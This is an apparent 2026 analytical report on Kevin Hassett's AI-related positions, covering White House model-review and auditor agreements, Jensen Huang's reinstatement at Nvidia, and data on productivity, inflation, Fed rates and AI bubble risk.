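White House officials continued to reject Hassett's comparison. "There will not be an FDA for AI," Sriram Krishnan, the departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* on July 3, two days after Anthropic's models became available again. He said that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). No such agency existed, but the government had just held up models from two of the leading companies.

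The voluntary system took shape on August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to a framework for government review. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the administration did not publish the framework, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about that. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the system is as voluntary as the order says.

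### The September accord and the auditors

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate voluntary accord on September 29. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), it contained safety promises but no deadlines. The first deadlines came from the companies' December 3 meeting with the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company must hire an outside auditor and have its own team monitoring the safety of its models.

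Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work before they have an agreed standard to apply. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no penalty for missing a deadline.

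Outside auditors would provide some of the independent checking that Hassett's comparison implied, and they could look at more than hacking. But they will work for the companies whose models they examine, while an FDA reviewer works for the government and can keep a drug off the market. The auditors' value will therefore depend heavily on how independent they are and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings.

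### Hassett's defense of Huang's return to Nvidia

By late November, Hassett was on television defending another of the administration's AI decisions. Jensen Huang had resigned on November 12 as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had taken over temporarily, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

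On November 22, Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and Nvidia announced the next day that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia said that information from senior government officials had made the board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The board's own investigation was continuing.

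Hassett gave interviews to CNN and CBS on November 29, which Jalonick (2026) covered in *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair*. He told CBS that the government should not choose companies' chief executives, but that nobody should lose a job over "the wrong facts." In his account, Trump made sure the directors had accurate information, and they then decided for themselves.

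This is hard to reconcile with Trump's comment that the board did "what we wanted them to do." Huang later told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The directors did vote, but they knew what the president wanted. Hassett was also not well placed to vouch for the process, since he said he had taken no part in the board's discussions and did not know whether the directors had received classified information, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Nvidia Board Received Information Needed Before Reinstating Huang* (2026).

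Hassett was more careful about the chips. He told CNN that if a few of the latest ones had reached "bad hands," the controls needed tightening. If older chips had got through, he said, China would gain only briefly, because the technology moves so fast. Four days later, Huang told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

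Hassett's argument that the harm would be temporary is plausible for a small number of older chips. It is weaker if the smuggling was large or continued for years, since each new generation of chips would also leak. It also fits poorly with the objection to the May draft that a 90-day delay was enough to threaten the American lead.

Hassett denied that the Commerce Department had been slow to act, saying it had referred the matter to the Justice Department about a year and a half earlier. Senators want to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick themselves, and the banking committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

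## Hassett's case that AI raises growth without inflation

Hassett argues that AI lets the economy grow faster without pushing up prices, and that the Federal Reserve therefore does not need to raise interest rates. He has argued this since at least October 2025, much more consistently than he has argued for testing AI models. Official figures for 2026 support about half of his case for growth without inflation. Productivity and business investment are growing strongly, but inflation has risen, and the Fed raised rates in September.

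### The argument

At a public event in October 2025, when he was one of five finalists for Fed chair, Hassett said AI had put the economy "in the midst of a huge positive supply shock," according to Axios' *Trump's economic adviser*. He called AI "quite a deflationary thing." A positive supply shock, such as a better machine or a good harvest, lets the economy produce more at given prices. When there is more to buy and people have the same amount to spend, prices tend to rise more slowly or even fall.

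Hassett applied this argument to interest rates. The Fed often raises rates when unemployment is very low, because employers competing for scarce workers push up wages and then prices. Hassett worked at the Fed in the 1990s, when Alan Greenspan was chair. As he tells it, Greenspan saw that computers were expanding supply, let unemployment stay low without raising rates, and "gave us three or four really great boom years." Hassett thought the Fed now had the same opportunity. He considered a crash in AI investment unlikely "because the productivity gains are so high."

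This view was convenient for a candidate for Fed chair, since Trump wanted lower rates. But Hassett kept arguing for it after Trump chose Kevin Warsh, so ambition cannot fully explain his position.

Hassett also attributed what he called "the biggest construction boom we've ever had" partly to Trump's 2025 tax law, in a television clip, Grabien's *NEC Dir. Kevin Hassett*. The law lets companies expense new factories, which means deducting the full cost from taxable profit in the first year instead of spreading it over decades. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that builds a $100 million factory saves $21 million immediately. Under the usual 39-year schedule, it would save about half a million dollars a year. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner, when it is worth more, so some factories that were not worth building before become worthwhile.

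In late 2025 Hassett forecast growth above 4% without inflation in the first half of 2026, and thought productivity growth might reach 4% that year. He compared AI to a good coach who helps people do their jobs better. He acknowledged that recent graduates were having trouble in the job market but expected the problem to pass quickly.

### What 4% growth requires

Output growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in labor productivity, or output per hour. If hours grow 0.5% in a year, 4% growth requires productivity to rise 3.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes this breakdown every quarter for nonfarm businesses, as in BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025* (2026). These are first estimates, at annual rates:

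| Quarter | Output | Hours | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.6% | −0.2% | 2.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

Productivity growth itself has three sources: more capital per hour worked, more skilled workers, and total factor productivity, which is the output that economists cannot explain by the inputs. In a simplified form:

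productivity growth = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in skills) + growth in total factor productivity

Labor's share is now about 53%, which leaves about 47% for capital. If capital per hour grows 3% and skills grow 0.4%, capital adds 1.4 percentage points and skills add 0.2. To reach 3.5%, total factor productivity would have to add the other 1.9 points.

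AI can raise productivity in two of these ways. A new data center is capital, and it is expensive to build and keep up to date. When an accountant uses AI to finish the same work in half the time, most of the gain is total factor productivity. Hassett's argument depends on large gains in total factor productivity, because a company that has to pay for increasingly expensive equipment has less room to cut prices.

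His growth forecast was too high for the period he named. The economy grew at annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth averaged 3% over the three quarters, which is good for an economy of this size but not the boom he described.

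Single quarters are a poor guide to growth. "Growth is 4%," Hassett said in a December 2025 interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2025). That had been true in the spring, but the economy grew only 0.2% in the fourth quarter, which included a government shutdown.

### Productivity, and AI's share of it

The latest productivity figures are good for Hassett. According to the Times of Oman's report on the BLS release, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the third-quarter growth came almost entirely from higher output, with hours nearly flat. The BLS also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will probably raise the third-quarter figure too, since it published it three weeks before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth by 0.9 points. Hassett had said that revisions might show more productivity growth than the first figures did, and so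 far he has been right.

Over a full year the gain is smaller. Productivity rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, a little over half the 4% Hassett thought possible. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. If this improvement lasts, it will raise living standards substantially.

It is harder to show that AI caused the faster productivity growth. The faster trend is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth also slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US* summary of the data, even though more companies were using AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* noted that adoption was still limited and was highest among large firms. Working from home and the rush of new businesses after the pandemic are other possible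 causes.

Research on programmers suggests why large gains at one task may not show up in the national figures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what does not work, and these steps now limit how quickly software is released. A 30% increase is still large, but programming is one of the jobs AI has changed most, so the gain across the whole economy is likely to be much smaller for now.

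The gap could also close, because companies took years to reorganize around earlier technologies and AI models have improved quickly since these researchers collected their data. Closing it would support Hassett's long-run case but not his claims about 2026.

### Why imported chips matter

AI investment adds less to GDP than companies spend on it because some of the money goes to imports. GDP measures production inside the United States, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million, imports by $70 million, and GDP by only $30 million. The subtraction removes foreign production already counted in the investment figure and does not mean that the imports did any harm.

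The effect was visible in the third quarter of 2026. In the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of nearly 13%, led by computers and related equipment, while trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth. Brown names imported chips as one reason for the drag from trade, though the 3.3 points also include all other imports and a fall in exports.

The imported chips can still raise productivity later, since a server is just as useful wherever its parts came from. But the strong investment figures are mainly evidence that companies expect AI to pay off, and they only weakly support Hassett's account of the tax law. Computers led the increase in investment, and manufacturing output grew only 1.3%. New factories take years to open, so it is too early to say that expensing them has failed, but they explain little of the current growth. The same law's deduction for equipment,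 which covers servers, may have contributed more.

### Prices and interest rates

Hassett's argument is weakest on inflation. In December 2025 his CBS interviewer put inflation at 2.8% by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, the Fed's preferred measure, compared with the Fed's target of 2%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that it was 3.8% by October 2026.

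He has repeatedly described inflation as lower than this. *Top White House Economist Points to 1.6% Inflation* (Richmond, 2026) reported that he cited a rate of 1.6% in early September, which former Fed officials disputed. *Hassett* (Campbell, 2026) reported that he said on September 28 that inflation was already at the 2% target and that more rate increases could hurt growth. He was probably looking at a few recent months instead of a full year. That method gives his claim some support, because PCE prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter, down from 5% in the second.

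The third quarter is the best evidence for his theory. A supply shock should raise growth and lower inflation, while a surge in demand should raise both. Growth nearly doubled that quarter and inflation fell, even excluding food and energy, from 3.3% to 2.5%. But the drop in inflation did not last. Prices rose 0.3% in August, 0.5% in September and 0.3% in October, an annual rate of about 4.5%.

On November 25 Hassett said inflation might be slightly above target but was not accelerating at all, according to 第一财经's *白宫经济顾问称当前通胀并未加速 美联储应重视供给侧因素* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But figures published the same day showed annual PCE inflation rising from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rising from 3.1% to 3.3%.

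Hassett can reasonably reply that much of this inflation has nothing to do with AI. The war with Iran has raised energy prices, and a central bank cannot increase the supply of oil by raising rates. Businesses' labor costs per unit of output rose only 2.4% over the year and fell in the third quarter, so wages are not driving prices up. Without the productivity gains, inflation might well be higher. But this is a much more modest claim than the one he made in 2025, because it makes AI only one of several influences on prices, and not strong enough to offset the others.

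Companies also decide how much of a productivity gain to pass on to customers. Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. Workers have not received much of the recent gain, and with inflation this high, customers don't seem to have either. Much of it has probably gone to profits. Competition may eventually force prices down, but Hassett's argument leaves out this delay.

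Some Fed officials think AI is making inflation worse. Building a data center takes electricians, chips and power now, while the productivity gains come later and may be smaller than companies hope. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that AI investment was adding to demand and price pressures, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He considered the timing and size of the productivity gains uncertain. Third-quarter GDP figures fit his view fairly well. Spending by American consumers and businesses grew 5.8%, while the country's output grew 4.3%.

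Even a genuine productivity boom can call for higher interest rates, because companies with profitable projects want to borrow more and people who expect higher incomes save less. Both raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If the Fed keeps its own rate unchanged while the neutral rate rises, it unintentionally stimulates the economy. In 2025 Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor on leave from the White House, argued that the neutral rate was much lower than most economists thought. When Axios asked Hassett whether he agreed, he did not address the question.

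The Fed did not follow Hassett's advice. On September 16 it raised rates by a quarter point, its first increase in more than three years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). In October it kept its rate at 3¾ to 4%. Warsh said then that productivity growth was strong but "inflation is too high" (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). He accepted Hassett's main premise but not his conclusion, partly because inflation had been above target for nearly six years.

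Higher interest rates may have little effect on AI investment. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, said in October 2025 that rates were not an important factor in data center investment (Roytburg, 2025, *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble*). If he is right, Hassett has less reason to fear that rate increases will stop the AI boom. But they would also do little to slow it, and would mainly hurt home buyers and smaller companies. Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) describes inflation from the boom as a problem that higher rates may not fix.

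By November Hassett was more cautious. He expected inflation to slow but gave no date, and said he would respect the judgment of Warsh and the Fed, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Offers No Timeline for Expected Inflation Slowdown* (2026).

### The Greenspan precedent

Hassett is right about the main point of the 1990s story. Greenspan suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, and he resisted colleagues who wanted to raise rates as unemployment fell. Later data largely supported him.

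But Greenspan could wait to raise rates because inflation was around 2% and falling for much of that period, helped by cheap oil and a strong dollar that made imports cheaper. Warsh faces inflation well above target, expensive energy and new tariffs. Productivity also grew faster under Greenspan, at roughly 2.5% to 3% a year in the second half of the 1990s. A Fed chair who copied Greenspan's method of watching whether inflation stayed low as unemployment fell might easily have raised rates in 2026.

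Hassett's account also leaves out how the 1990s boom ended. Greenspan eventually raised rates by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, and technology shares crashed in the spring of 2000. Investors lost a great deal of money even though the decade's productivity gains were real. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Warning* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index took well over a decade to return to its 2000 peak.

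### Jobs

Hassett was right to distrust a survey in which chief executives expected employment to fall in 2026. When a CBS interviewer cited it in December 2025, he replied that the executives lacked the broad view that the official data would give. The job market in 2026 has been better than many employers expected. In October Warsh said payrolls were growing noticeably faster than the year before and unemployment was lower.

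In a CNN interview, posted by Grabien as *CNN’s Tapper to Kevin Hassett*, Hassett said people were losing their jobs at the lowest rate since World War II. Layoffs are low, at 1.6 million in September. But the layoff rate is a poor measure of how graduates are doing, because they suffer when companies stop hiring. National totals can look healthy while entry-level jobs disappear, so these figures do not show whether Hassett was right that the graduates' problem would pass quickly.

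Hours worked are a better test of his claim that AI helps workers as well as output. They rose just 0.1% in the third quarter. One quarter proves little, but if output keeps growing at nearly 4% while hours barely rise, AI will seem to be replacing workers more than helping them.

### The bubble question and the Treasury draft

In a CBS interview on November 29, 2026, Hassett again addressed the risk of a bubble, calling the AI boom a "much, much different situation" from the dot-com bubble (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He said AI companies were making a lot of money and helping other companies succeed, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *白宫高官再为AI行情“撑腰* (2026).

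The comparison with the worst dot-com companies is fair. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, had about $6 million in revenue in 1999, raised about $90 million from private investors that year, and went into liquidation less than a year after going public. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. The company still had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, because that figure includes costs that use no cash, such as shares given to employees. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost $709 million in the third quarter. "Making a lot of money" describes Nvidia and the big cloud companies much better than it describes some of their customers.

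Powell had made the same contrast with the dot-coms a year earlier. Goldman Sachs economists were also reassuring, and Roytburg reports that they put AI investment at less than 1% of GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. That comparison is out of date. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that the largest technology firms were investing $750 billion in AI that year. This is more than 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad.

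Profits and productivity gains do not rule out a bubble. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that transformative technologies have often attracted more investment than they could repay. Its examples include the canals of the 1830s and the British railways of the 1840s, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. People kept using the railways long after investors had lost their money. Hassett's argument that a crash is unlikely because the gains are real does not account for how much investors have paid for them.

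Treasury analysts were also worried about an AI bust. In July 2026 NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report* described a leaked draft that career staff had written for Bessent, Warsh and financial regulators. The analysts agreed with Hassett that leading AI companies were more mature, more profitable and financially healthier than the dot-coms. They expected a bust to cause a milder immediate crash than the one in the early 2000s. But they found that AI companies were more deeply tied into the economy than the dot-coms had been, so a downturn would spread to banks, private lenders, utilities and chipmakers and slow growth.

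The draft had not received formal approval, and a Treasury spokesperson dismissed it as unvetted, saying it did not represent the department's views. But its authors were contradicting their own department's public message, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

The analysts and Hassett drew opposite conclusions from the links between AI companies. When technology shares fell sharply in early November, Hassett admitted that some companies might have too much debt. But he said that stronger firms owned shares in these companies, had lent them money, and could buy or finance any that got into trouble, according to 财联社. Such a rescue would probably work if one company failed because of its own mistakes. The prospect is much less reassuring if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because the stronger firms would be losing money on the same investments.
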